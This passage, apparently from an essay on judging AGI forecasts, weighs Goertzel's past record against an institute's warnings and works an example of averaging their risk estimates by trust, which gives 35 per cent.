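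One commenter applied this to Goertzel, who had run an AGI company with more than 100 employees during the dot-com boom. Goertzel believed he had been close to success when the bubble burst, though human-level AI still seemed far away in 2012. That is a reason to doubt his confidence in OpenCog. The institute had no comparable record to check, but that doesn't count in its favor.

The method can give a result that neither side would like. Suppose a bystander takes the institute's intuition to mean a 95 per cent chance of disaster and Goertzel's to mean 5 per cent, and trusts Goertzel twice as much. The weighted average is ⅓ × 95 + ⅔ × 5, or 35 per cent. The institute would call that figure complacent, and it is below the "most probably" that would have made Goertzel stop.
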